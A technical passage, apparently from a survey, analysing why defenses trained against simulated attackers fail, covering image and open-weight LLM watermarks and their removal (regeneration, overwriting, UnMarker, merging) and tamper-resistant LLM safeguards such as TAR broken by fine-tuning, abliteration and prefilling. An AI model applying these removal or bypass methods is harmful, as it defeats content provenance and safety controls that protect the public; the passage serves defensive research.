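IMMA prevented more than half of the recovery, but the attacked model still produced over twice as much nudity as before the attack. IMMA did worse in a second test, on Van Gogh's style, which returned within ten epochs of LoRA training, as it did with ESD alone. Both attacks used the ordinary kind of adaptation that IMMA is meant to prevent, so these failures look more like a weak defense than one overfitted to its simulated attacker.

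## Watermarks trained against simulated removal

The developer of an image watermark has an advantage over the developer of an unlearned open-weight model, because attackers receive only the marked image and the developer can keep the software that reads the mark. The developer can therefore train the software that hides a message together with the software that reads it, simulating damage to the image between the two steps.

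### Hiding a message and reading it back

Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) introduced this design in *HiDDeN*, and most neural watermarks still follow it. An *encoder* network takes an image $I$ and a message $m$, which is a string of bits, and produces a nearly identical image that carries the message. A *noise layer* $N$ distorts the marked image, for example by cropping or blurring it. A *decoder* network receives the distorted image and tries to read the message. Training adjusts the encoder $E$ and the decoder $D$ together to minimize

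$$\mathbb{E}_{I,m,N}\Big[L_M\big(m,\,D(N(E(I,m)))\big)+\lambda_I L_I\big(I,\,E(I,m)\big)+\lambda_G L_G\big(E(I,m)\big)\Big].$$

The first term, $L_M$, is the error in the decoded message. $L_I$ is the average squared change to the image, and $L_G$ penalizes images that a third network recognizes as marked. The positive numbers $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_G$ set how much invisibility matters relative to readability.

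The third network, which Zhu and colleagues call an adversary, is trained only to detect the mark. The noise layer simulates removal. It has no trainable parameters and applies distortions from a fixed list, so it is one of the sampling inner loops described earlier.

Zhu and colleagues hid 30 bits in small color images and trained one model with no distortion, six with one distortion each, and one with a different distortion in every batch. After JPEG compression, the model trained without distortion read 50% of the bits correctly, which is no better than guessing. Training with simulated JPEG raised this to 85%. The simulation was only approximate, because real JPEG rounds numbers off and gradients can't pass through rounding, but the trained model also resisted real JPEG compression.

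The model trained on all the distortions was nearly as accurate as the models trained on just one. When everything outside a square of the marked image was replaced with the original pixels, it recovered 94% of the bits, compared with 97% for the model trained on that distortion alone. But its mark was stronger. Based on the standard signal-to-noise measure, the squared change to the image's brightness was roughly thirteen times as large as in the model trained without distortions.

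### A longer list

Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2020) designed *StegaStamp* to hide web links in images so that the links survive printing and photographing. During training, they simulated a camera by tilting the image (moving each corner by up to 10% of the image's width), blurring it, shifting its colors and brightness, adding noise and applying JPEG compression at a quality between 50 and 100. The strengths of these distortions were random and started near zero. The loss has the same structure as HiDDeN's, but with three measures of visible change instead of two.

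The decoder trained on this simulation worked on real photographs. Tancik and colleagues used six printers and screens to produce images, then photographed them with three cameras. Across 1,890 photographs, the decoder read 98.7% of the bits correctly. It also worked on partly covered images, which were not part of its training.

They then trained models on only parts of the list. A model trained only on noise, color changes and JPEG compression failed under even slight warping or blurring. A model trained only on warping and blurring also resisted JPEG compression, perhaps because blurring and compression both remove fine detail, but it was sensitive to color changes.

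A more faithful simulation can make the problem worse. Tancik and colleagues compared StegaStamp with Light Field Messaging, which was trained using a network that imitates how photographing a screen changes an image. The data for that network included over a million photographs from 25 pairs of screens and cameras. The Light Field Messaging watermark worked fairly well on screens but failed on printed images, because it had learned to survive only the changes caused by photographing a screen.

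### Letting the inner loop choose the distortion

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Shallow Watermarking* that watermarks trained with a noise layer are usually weak against distortions missing from their training. One response is to replace the list with a network $A$ that learns to damage the message:

$$\min_{E,D}\;\max_{A\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{I,m}\Big[L_M\big(m,\,D(A(E(I,m)))\big)\Big]+\text{(visible change)}.$$

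The set $\mathcal{S}$ limits how much $A$ may alter the image, since otherwise $A$ could paint it black. Distortion-agnostic watermarking takes this approach and also adds redundant bits, so that the decoder can recover the message even if it misreads some of them. This method reportedly performs as well as or better than training on a fixed list. It is the only design described so far with an inner loop that optimizes.

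The search still covers only the attacks that $A$ can produce. A network that makes small local changes, for example, may never learn to rotate the picture. The defender no longer has to list distortions but must choose the attack network and its limit.

Li and colleagues watermark images without simulating any attacks. They fix a small decoder with random weights, designed to be insensitive to distortions, and adjust each image until the decoder reliably outputs the right message. They report strong robustness to various unknown distortions.

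### Detection with and without a simulated distortion

In 2024, An, Ding and colleagues published *WAVES*, a benchmark with 26 attacks, and used it to test three watermarks, StegaStamp, Stable Signature and Tree-Ring. Stable Signature fine-tunes part of an image generator so that every image it produces carries a mark that a network trained on distorted images can read. Tree-Ring places a pattern in the random noise from which a generator starts. It is a useful control because it involves no training against distortions.

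The table shows the percentage of marked images that the detector still recognized, averaged over several strengths of each attack. The detector was set to flag 0.1% of unmarked images by mistake. The last column gives the loss of image quality for the StegaStamp images, on a scale that An and colleagues set so that a tenth of all attacked images fall below 0.1 and a tenth above 0.9.

| Attack | In StegaStamp's training? | StegaStamp | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring | Quality loss |
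|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | yes | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 0.32 |
| Noise | yes | 100 | 87.0 | 98.0 | 0.36 |
| JPEG compression | yes | 99.8 | 79.3 | 92.9 | 0.26 |
| Blur | yes | 41.4 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 1.20 |
| Rotation | no | 35.7 | 59.4 | 37.5 | 0.62 |
| Cropping and enlarging | no | 54.0 | 99.5 | 33.2 | 0.45 |
| Erasing a part | no | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 0.48 |
| Regeneration | no | 94.3 | 0.1 | 61.2 | 0.33 |
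| Regeneration, four rounds | no | 90.9 | 0.0 | 44.3 | 0.48 |
| Adversarial change | no | 100 | 99.9 | 49.9 | 0.10 |

In a regeneration attack, another AI model redraws the image with similar content. In the adversarial attack shown here, the attacker trains a substitute detector and looks for a tiny change to the image that fools it, hoping the same change will fool the real detector.

StegaStamp did almost perfectly on three of the four distortions it was trained on. The exception was blur, which damaged the pictures more than anything else in the table and was probably stronger than the blur used in training. Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, argue that recording only whether a distortion was in training hides such cases. They label each test distortion as absent from training, within the range of strengths used in training, or of a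 trained kind but outside that range. Developers who train a watermark on blur and test it on blur of a different width usually say the watermark generalizes to unseen distortions.

StegaStamp did badly on rotation and cropping, two distortions its designers had not simulated. Tree-Ring, which was not trained against simulated distortions at all, did about as badly on rotation and worse on cropping, so overfitting may not be the cause. StegaStamp also withstood regeneration far better than either of the other two watermarks, although it was not trained for that. An and colleagues credit the distortions in its training, but the strength of the mark may matter as much, since StegaStamp changes the image more visibly than most other watermarks do.

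Stable Signature trains the last stage of the image generator, which turns an internal representation into pixels, to add the mark. Regeneration removes the mark because it passes the picture through a different last stage that was not trained to add it. This attack removed nearly every mark and reduced image quality less than rotation did.

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, covers many more watermarks, testing 32 of them against 34 attacks. Many modern methods, especially those trained on a broad range of distortions, tolerated moderate JPEG compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops, but many of these failed when the image was rotated by 30 degrees. The most damaging attacks regenerated the image with a recent image generator.

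Abud and colleagues also compared 24 watermarks that developers add to finished images, using five collections of pictures of different sizes. Random guessing would get half the bits wrong. On the smallest pictures, the decoders misread an average of 20% of the bits after JPEG compression at quality 50 and 37% after regeneration attacks. On the largest, they misread 7% and 31%. Larger pictures help against JPEG because the decoders shrink the image before reading it, which averages out small errors. Shrinking does little against regeneration, which replaces the content.

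How much quality the attacker loses depends on the measure. Regenerated images differed considerably from the originals, but on measures that use only the picture itself, they scored at or near the top, sometimes above the marked original. A photographer would regard the changes as damage, but someone who only wants a convincing fake probably wouldn't mind them.

Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, two watermarks that did much better under regeneration, write the mark into the generator's starting noise, as Tree-Ring does. Their resistance comes from where they place the mark, and neither uses a simulated attacker. However, they work only for images that the developer generates, and anyone running an open-weight generator can avoid the mark by starting from ordinary noise.

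Robust-Wide, designed to survive edits by an AI image editor, was the most consistently resilient of the added watermarks across both distortions and adversarial attacks. Training against a harder simulated attack may therefore protect a watermark against much more than that attack. However, Abud and colleagues found no watermark that withstood every distortion and attack.

### Attackers who know the watermark

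WAVES mostly used general-purpose attacks, and the attacker never knew which watermark was in use. In the NeurIPS 2024 challenge "Erasing the Invisible", contestants received 300 marked images in each of two tracks, according to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025). In one track, unlike in WAVES, they knew the watermarking method but not its parameters, and in the other they knew nothing about the watermark. The organizers scored entries on the share of images in which the mark was still detectable and on the loss of image quality.

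StegaStamp was the most robust watermark in WAVES, where 94% of its marks were still detectable after regeneration. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the team that placed fifth of 65 in the challenge erased the StegaStamp mark from all 150 test images, with a quality loss of 0.130 on the challenge's own scale. StegaStamp's designers had simulated cameras and printers, not deliberate removal, so their results were not evidence that the watermark could resist this attacker.

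The winning idea in that entry was to write over the mark, and Abud and colleagues found that many other methods have the same weakness. When they marked an image a second time with the same method and a new message, the first message usually became unreadable. Some methods use a secret key, and their marks can survive if the second mark uses a different key, but most neural watermarks for finished images have no key. Neither HiDDeN's nor StegaStamp's list of distortions includes anything like a second watermark.

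DCT CAISS, an older method that uses no neural network, spreads its message across an image's frequencies by a fixed rule. It resisted being overwritten by a second DCT CAISS watermark. Abud and colleagues also ran a dedicated removal attack at increasing strengths. Decoding fell to the level of guessing for nearly every watermark within the same narrow range of strengths, but errors for DCT CAISS reached only about 35%, even at much greater strength. The trained watermarks seem to share a weakness that this attack exploits, although an attack designed for DCT CAISS might work better against it.

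UnMarker, a 2025 attack, searches for changes to the parts of an image where hidden marks tend to lie. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) describes two versions of it. One disturbs fine detail, and the other makes smoother changes to target marks such as StegaStamp's, which lie in broad, gradual patterns that the first version may not reach. *DeMark* (2026) notes that the attack visibly reduces image quality and can take up to five minutes per image.

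UnMarker can also defeat watermarks, such as Tree-Ring, that weren't trained against a simulated attacker. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), the detector recognized only 18% of Tree-Ring images after UnMarker combined with slight cropping, and 56% after GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, had redrawn them. Overfitting to a simulated attacker can't explain these failures. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* proposes a watermark built to withstand UnMarker. That defense should be judged by how well it withstands later attacks.

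### Training on a distortion without learning to resist it

Training on a simulated distortion can also fail to protect a watermark against that same distortion. Bistroń and Piotrowski studied watermarks that store one bit in each square block of an image. They trained an encoder and decoder together without any distortion, then froze the encoder and trained three further versions of the decoder. They trained all three on color changes and slight blur, adding real video compression for the second and real JPEG compression for the third. The table gives the percentage of bits each decoder misread, with an asterisk where its training had included the distortion at that strength.

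| | No distortions | Color and blur | With video compression | With JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight blur | 1.64 | 0.01* | 0.02* | 0.02* |
| Speckles on 5% of the image | 40.5 | 7.5 | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Mild video compression | 10.9 | 13.2 | 20.3* | 18.9 |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 28.8 | 32.9 | 37.2 | 39.5* |

Training on color changes and blur made the decoder better at reading images with those distortions. It also helped with speckles, which no decoder had seen in training. Training on compression made the decoder worse at reading compressed images, and it removed the resistance to speckles that training on color and blur would otherwise have given. The defense was therefore weak against its own simulated attacker, though a test on unseen distortions alone might have suggested overfitting.

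Bistroń and Piotrowski attribute this to the frozen encoder, which stores the message in a form that compression erases. The decoder can't recover information that is no longer in the image. HiDDeN's results fit this explanation, since its encoder was trained for JPEG along with the decoder and learned to hide the message elsewhere. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

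The designers froze the encoder for a practical reason. Training an encoder requires passing a gradient back through the distortion, and real video compression, like real JPEG, blocks that gradient. Training only the decoder avoids this problem, so it can use the real compression software. To train the encoder, a defender has to replace the compression with a smoother approximation, which makes the simulated attack less realistic.

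Training against rotation fails for another reason. The decoder looks for each bit in a particular place, and rotation, like cropping, moves the bits. Bistroń and Piotrowski halved the brightness of one set of images and cropped those in another to half their area, changes that were equally severe by a standard pixel-by-pixel measure. The decoder trained without distortions misread 0.01% of the bits in the darkened images and 49% in the cropped ones. Training another decoder on rotations of up to 10 degrees barely helped. Errors fell from 2.1% to 1.8% at 5 degrees, and from 22.1% to 21.8% at 10 degrees.

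A defender can deal with this by adding a step that finds the image's original alignment before reading the message. Abud and colleagues found that watermarks with this step resisted rotation much better than similar ones without it. When an attack breaks an assumption built into the decoder's design, changing the design may help more than simulating the attack.

### Marks carried in a model's weights

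Some watermarks depend on a special way of generating text, which the user of an open-weight model can switch off. Developers have therefore tried to train the watermarking behavior into the weights, but an attacker can try to remove it by changing the weights.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) calls the ability to survive such changes *durability* and tests whether existing watermarks survive storing weights at lower precision, deleting weights, merging the model with another, and fine-tuning. People make all four changes for ordinary reasons, so they can remove a watermark without meaning to.

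A developer can put any of these changes into an inner loop. In the general formula for bilevel defenses, $a(\theta)$ becomes the altered model and the safety loss measures how badly the detector reads its text. The changes differ greatly in cost. A training round that simulates fine-tuning needs many steps of it, as TAR's did. A simple merge takes one line of arithmetic. If $\theta_w$ are the marked weights, $\theta_0$ those of the model before marking, and $\alpha$ the share given to the unmarked model, merging the two gives

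$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_w+\alpha\,\theta_0=\theta_0+(1-\alpha)(\theta_w-\theta_0).$$

The merge keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the change that carries the mark. An equal merge with the unmarked model leaves half of that change, and a second leaves a quarter. A mark trained to survive at half strength may therefore fail after one more round of the same attack. An attacker can vary the number of rounds, just as an attacker against TAR can vary the number of fine-tuning steps.

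*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark for open language models designed specifically to survive merging. Earlier studies had merged the marked model only with its unmarked original. This paper also tests merges with several fine-tuned models, repeated rounds of merging and three merging algorithms, which are the variations a test of merging attacks should include. Merging with the unmarked original turned out to be close to the worst case, so other researchers can use it as a quick first test. A watermark that survives merging may still not survive fine-tuning, which can move the weights in directions that no merge would.

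Researchers have also put marks in a model's weights to prove who owns it, and these marks have a longer record of failure. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, observe that several methods presented as resistant to removal later failed against new or better-tuned attackers. They therefore looked for a mark with a mathematical guarantee.

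### Guarantees for a stated set of changes

Their tool is *randomized smoothing*, which researchers first used to protect image classifiers. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) gives the definition. Let $h$ be a decoder that assigns a reading to an image $x$, and let $\epsilon$ be random noise. The smoothed decoder is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\big(h(x+\epsilon)=c\big).$$

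In practice the defender adds noise to the image many times, reads each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Suppose the message is a single bit, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the decoder reads a noisy copy correctly with probability $p$. If an attacker changes the image by $\delta$, the probability of a correct reading can't fall below

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

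where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal and $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The majority stays correct as long as this probability exceeds one half, so the guarantee holds for every change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, because $R$ covers every change of that length. It is robust in the sense introduced earlier, with the size of the change in place of the number of training steps.

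But the guarantee can cover a very small set of changes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with $\sigma=0.1$, and a decoder that reads 99% of noisy copies correctly, $R$ is about 0.23. An image of the size StegaStamp uses has 480,000 values. Brightening each by one level out of 255, which nobody would notice, is a change of length 2.7, more than ten times the guaranteed radius. The mark would very probably survive this change, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. Rotation and regeneration are much farther outside the radius.

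*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) extends smoothing to attackers who forge marks as well as those who remove them. The best of the three versions tested smooths the message as a whole, which accounts for correlations between errors in different bits. Smoothing also improved resistance in ordinary tests, so it may be useful even where the guarantee no longer holds.

Bansal and colleagues apply the same idea to weights. They guarantee that nobody can remove the mark without changing the model's weights by more than a stated distance, and they also report better results than earlier methods in ordinary tests. The guarantee is only useful if it is hard for an attacker to go past that distance, and moving a large model's weights a long way is easy. By the estimate given earlier for SAM, a single fine-tuning step could move an 8-billion-parameter model by as much as 0.45. The rescaling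 of matrices described earlier can also move the weights a long way. It wouldn't by itself erase a mark in the model's behavior, but the guarantee would no longer apply to whatever the attacker did next.

### Whether any watermark can resist every attacker

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that under certain assumptions, no amount of training can make a watermark *strong*, meaning that an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without significantly reducing the output's quality. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether an output is still good. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often and that, with enough repetition, can lead from any good output to any other.

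The attacker makes an alteration, keeps it if the output is still good, and repeats. After enough rounds the result is close to a random choice among all good outputs, and where the attacker began hardly matters. A usable detector, however, must rarely flag outputs made without its key. If it flags such outputs with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}$, and the attacker's result differs from a truly random good output by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}$, then

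$$\mathbb{P}(\text{mark detected})\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}+\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}.$$

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a mixing error of 1%, the detector finds the mark at most 1.1% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to know how the watermark works. The proof holds whether the defender trained against a list of distortions, an optimizing network or nothing.

The argument depends mainly on the second assumption, which would fail if good outputs were so few and so different that small changes couldn't lead from one to another. This could be true of a short factual answer or a program with strict requirements, although such outputs also leave little room to hide a mark. The assumption is more plausible for essays and pictures. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, since better models are better at judging and editing outputs.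 When they carried out the attack, it removed three watermarks for language models, as well as watermarks from models that handle images, with only minor loss of quality.

The usual reply is that a watermark can be useful without being strong. Removal is possible under the theorem, but it still requires repeated alterations and judgments. Most people who pass on a generated picture don't try to remove anything, so a mark that survives compression and resizing will identify many images. The effort required can also deter people who work in bulk. At UnMarker's upper figure of five minutes per image, removing the watermarks from a million images would take a single machine more than nine years.

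The effort needed to remove a watermark changes over time. Regeneration attacks improve whenever image generators do, with no extra work by the attacker, and published tools spare later attackers from inventing their own. Making removal laborious also protects least against someone with a single fake to spread, who has to clean only one image.

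## Why a defense fits the attacker it was trained on

Defenses for things as different as language models, image generators and watermarks often work much better against the simulated attack than against slightly different ones, partly because of how they are trained. The outer loop has no information about real attackers, only a measure of the damage done by the attack simulated in the inner loop. Any change to the model that lowers this measure counts as progress, whether or not it would hinder other attackers.

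### A simulated attacker that is too weak

Let $V(\theta)$ be the safety loss after the most damaging attack that the threat model allows, and $\hat V(\theta)$ the loss after the attack that the inner loop finds. The inner loop's attack is one of the allowed ones, so it can't do more damage than the worst of them:

$$\hat V(\theta)=V(\theta)-G(\theta),\qquad G(\theta)\ge 0.$$

The gap $G$ is large if the inner loop stops before the attack has had its full effect, uses a bad learning rate or gets stuck. A constant gap would make $\hat V$ too low but wouldn't distort the training. In practice the gap depends on the weights, which the defender changes to lower $\hat V$. It can do this by reducing the real danger $V$ or by widening the gap, with weights on which the inner loop attacks badly, and the objective rewards both equally.

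In the one-weight example, raising the curvature $h$ from 15 to 25 moved the simulated attacker's result from 0.001 to 58. But an attacker who can choose the learning rate reaches zero in one step at either curvature, by setting $\eta=1/h$. The higher curvature therefore added no protection against this second attacker, and the whole improvement came from a wider gap between the two attackers' results.

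To narrow the gap between simulated and real attackers, MLAC trains the attacker's learning rate along with the defense, and TAR draws from six simulated attackers. These measures make the gap harder to exploit, but real attackers can still differ from the simulated ones.

### A simulation that ends too soon

Even a well-tuned inner loop runs for a fixed number of steps, and the objective doesn't measure what happens after them. Suppose the defender in the one-weight example makes the loss very flat, with $h=0.5$. At the simulated learning rate of 0.1, the attacker has only reduced $w$ to 0.60 after ten steps, so the defense seems to have worked. If the attacker continues, $w$ falls below the success threshold of 0.1 at step 45, compared with step 4 when $h=5$. The flatter loss does slow the attacker, but a ten-step simulation can't show whether it would stop the attacker permanently.

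Longer simulations help, but extending the simulation takes far more computation than extending the attack. TAR runs its 64-step simulation 750 times, so each extra simulated step adds 750 steps to training, while the attacker runs each extra step only once. Simulating 1,000 steps would have taken 750,000 fine-tuning steps instead of 48,000. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the simulation's length as a trade-off between computation and robustness, and chose 64 steps as a compromise.

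### An outer gradient that ignores the attacker's response

If the attacker takes $T$ steps of plain gradient descent, the exact effect of the released weights $\theta_0$ on the attacked weights $\theta_T$, which the outer loop needs to know, is

$$\frac{\partial\theta_T}{\partial\theta_0}=(I-\eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_1)(I-\eta H_0),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step $t$. TAR's first-order shortcut treats the attack's displacement of the weights, $\Delta$, as a constant. The whole product then becomes the identity matrix $I$, as if any change to the released weights would carry over unaltered to the attacked ones.

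With $\eta=0.1$, $h=5$ and ten steps, the exact derivative in the one-weight example is $(1-0.5)^{10}$, or about 0.001, but the approximation uses 1. The attack undoes nearly all of any move the defender makes in the starting weight away from the attacker's goal, so the approximation overstates the gain from that move by a factor of about 1,000. The error differs at other curvatures.

| Derivative of the final $w$ with respect to the initial $w$ | $h=5$ | $h=15$ | $h=25$ |
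|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, nine steps | 0.002 | −0.002 | −38 |
| Exact, ten steps | 0.001 | 0.001 | 58 |
| Approximation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $h=25$ the approximation is far too small, and after nine steps it has the wrong sign at both higher curvatures. A real model has a different curvature in each direction, so the errors can change both the direction and the size of the defender's update.

The approximation also misses the effect of curvature on the attack. At $h=25$, a small increase in $h$ changes the final weight by about 38 times that amount, but treating $\Delta$ as constant gives an effect of zero. TAR's outer loop therefore gets no direct signal that a steeper loss would make the attack diverge. It can only make the model worse at the points that the simulated attackers reached. Those points depend on the attacker's data and learning rate, which may be one reason the protection also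 depends on them. The loss could still become steeper indirectly, because a model that works normally at the released weights and badly a short distance away must change its behavior quickly somewhere in between. No one has tested this explanation.

Exact gradients would be hard to compute because they require so much memory. Storing an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight takes 16 gigabytes, so keeping the weights from all 64 steps would take about a terabyte. The eight processors that Tamirisa and colleagues used had 640 gigabytes of memory in total.

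They borrowed the approximation from meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that a model can quickly adapt to new tasks. Those weights should be close to a good solution, so a few small steps are enough and the approximation stays fairly accurate. In the one-weight example, it is accurate only when $\eta hT$ is much less than 1, so a longer simulation makes the attacker more realistic but the gradient less accurate. TAR's protection improved as its inner loop grew from 8 to 64 steps, so the gain in realism seems to have mattered more over that range.

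### Breaking the optimizer instead of removing the knowledge

An attack can fail because the model no longer contains what the attacker wants, or because fine-tuning no longer works properly. The safety loss after a simulated attack is the same in both cases. Removing dangerous biology knowledge from a model is difficult because it overlaps with harmless knowledge that the defender wants to keep. Disrupting fine-tuning is probably easier, because the outer loop only has to make training go wrong along the paths that the simulated attackers take.

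There is good evidence that the knowledge remains in the defended models. Training a TAR-defended model on harmless text brought much of it back, and some attacks need no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested two such attacks, abliteration and prefilling, on models defended with TAR and SEAM. Abliteration removes the internal activation pattern that produces refusals, and prefilling writes the first words of the model's answer for it. With the safeguards in place and no attack, harmful requests succeeded less than 10% of the time. The two attacks raised this to between 16% and 97%.

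How TAR disrupts fine-tuning is less clear. The spike in the attacker's early gradients suggests a loss that is too steep for a full-sized first step. But Rosati and colleagues found that the weight matrices of TAR and several other defended models were no more extreme than those of the original Llama model. They suspect these defenses instead make the loss unusually flat for harmful data.

They tested this with the attack that had defeated SAM by making the loss steeper. TAR had previously held accuracy on the biology questions to 30% for 510 steps. With this change, the attacks ended after 70 steps on average, with accuracy at 51%, although at least one run broke the model. The same change sped up the attack on an undefended model from 100 steps to 20, so part of the effect is unrelated to TAR. The two findings could both hold if the loss is steep at first and flat farther on. In both accounts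 the defense hinders the attacker's optimization, and an attacker who optimizes differently can get around it.

### The precedent of obfuscated gradients

Researchers had met this problem earlier with *adversarial examples*, images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one machine-learning conference and found that seven had only made this gradient useless. Some included operations that have no gradient, some added randomness, and some passed the image through such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying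 within the attack limits specified for each defense.

One of these attacks uses the same approximation as TAR. Suppose a defense cleans the image with a function $g$ that has no usable gradient but changes the image very little. The attacker runs $g$ as usual, then calculates the gradient as though $g$ had done nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

An attacker can use an inaccurate gradient because they need only one success and can check whether the altered image fools the classifier, taking more steps if it doesn't. A defender who uses an inaccurate gradient can check the defense only against the simulated attacks, but it must also hold against attacks that weren't simulated.

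Athalye and colleagues distinguish defenses designed to obstruct gradients from those that learn to do so in training, which are the closer parallel to bilevel defenses. They list five signs that a defense obstructs gradients, including a weaker attack that beats a stronger one. For example, an attacker who can see only a classifier's outputs should never do better than one who can also see its weights. TAR shows a similar sign. An attacker who trains all the weights can make any change that LoRA can, yet the LoRA attack succeeded where a matching attack on all the weights did not fully recover the knowledge. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a complete test, although some defenses obstruct gradients without showing them.

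The two defenses that did not rely on obstructed gradients both used *adversarial training*, in which an inner loop searches for damaging alterations. One of them, which used a multi-step inner loop, still classified 47% of the altered images correctly under the new attacks, so simulating an attacker can produce real robustness. But that defense's threat model allowed each pixel to change by only about 3% of its range, which leaves far fewer attacks to search than all the ways of fine-tuning a language model.

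### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with a weaker inner loop gives the clearest example of overfitting to an attacker. The cheapest inner loop takes a single step, which changes every pixel by the maximum amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big).$$

A stronger attack takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, and then attacked them with 50 steps and ten random restarts. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255.

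| Attack simulated in training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 levels, from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of 10 levels, from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16 levels, from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues named the failure *catastrophic overfitting*, because robustness to the multi-step attack appears early in training and then suddenly vanishes. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines it as overfitting to the weaker attack, which is different from ordinary overfitting to the training images. The paper also finds it with another one-step attack.

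A defender who watches only the simulated attack cannot see the collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked one run in detail. Accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The gap $G$ was small for most of the training, then grew very quickly. Until the collapse, the multi-step attack had never raised the loss more than 5% above the level the one-step attack reached.

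The second row of the table is evidence that a weak inner loop can be good enough. Wong and colleagues concluded that defenders don't need strong attackers during training, provided the simulated examples cover the whole threat model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that starting from a random point is a fragile remedy. One-step training with a random start worked when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 9 levels, but robustness fell to zero at 10.

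Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disproved the explanation based on coverage. Wong and colleagues had thought the model overfitted to maximum-size changes, because a step from the original image always changes pixels by the maximum allowed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a model with a multi-step attack restricted to maximum-size changes, and it was as robust as one trained without the restriction (50.6% against 50.5%). They think the random start helps mainly because it makes the average change smaller.

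### Why the collapse happens

A one-step attack finds the worst allowed change only if the loss is nearly linear across the whole allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that when robustness collapses, the loss becomes sharply curved, and the gradient at the original image no longer points toward the worst change. They prevented this with a penalty that keeps the gradients at nearby points aligned. Curvature explains how the one-step attack fails, but not why training makes the loss curved.

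In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) answered part of that question by causing the collapse deliberately. They added a faint pattern to each image that identified its category, and set the attacker's limit low enough that one-step training normally works. If the pattern was much weaker than the attacker's limit, the model ignored it. If it was much stronger, the model could rely on it safely. When the two were about equal, robustness collapsed. Before the collapse, the model used both the pattern and the original picture. Afterwards it used only the pattern, like an ordinarily trained model. They conclude that catastrophic overfitting is a shortcut in which the model uses easy features instead of learning the harder ones that robustness requires. Disrupting fine-tuning without removing knowledge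 may be a similar shortcut, although this experiment was on images.

Other papers describe the collapse differently. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the model forgets features that several categories share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the one-step change to a weak backdoor trigger, which the model learns to recognize. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a collapse of the inner problem and mixes in examples from earlier attacks to prevent it. These accounts are compatible, since a model that recognizes the simulated attack has less need for features that resist other attacks.

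The newest explanation is that the weights drift in a direction that reduces robustness but barely changes the training loss. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a model every 100 batches and compared its weights with their running average. Over 100 batches, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed robust. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the weights after the collapse removed about 70% of the robustness but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, so minimizing that loss would do little to reverse the drift.

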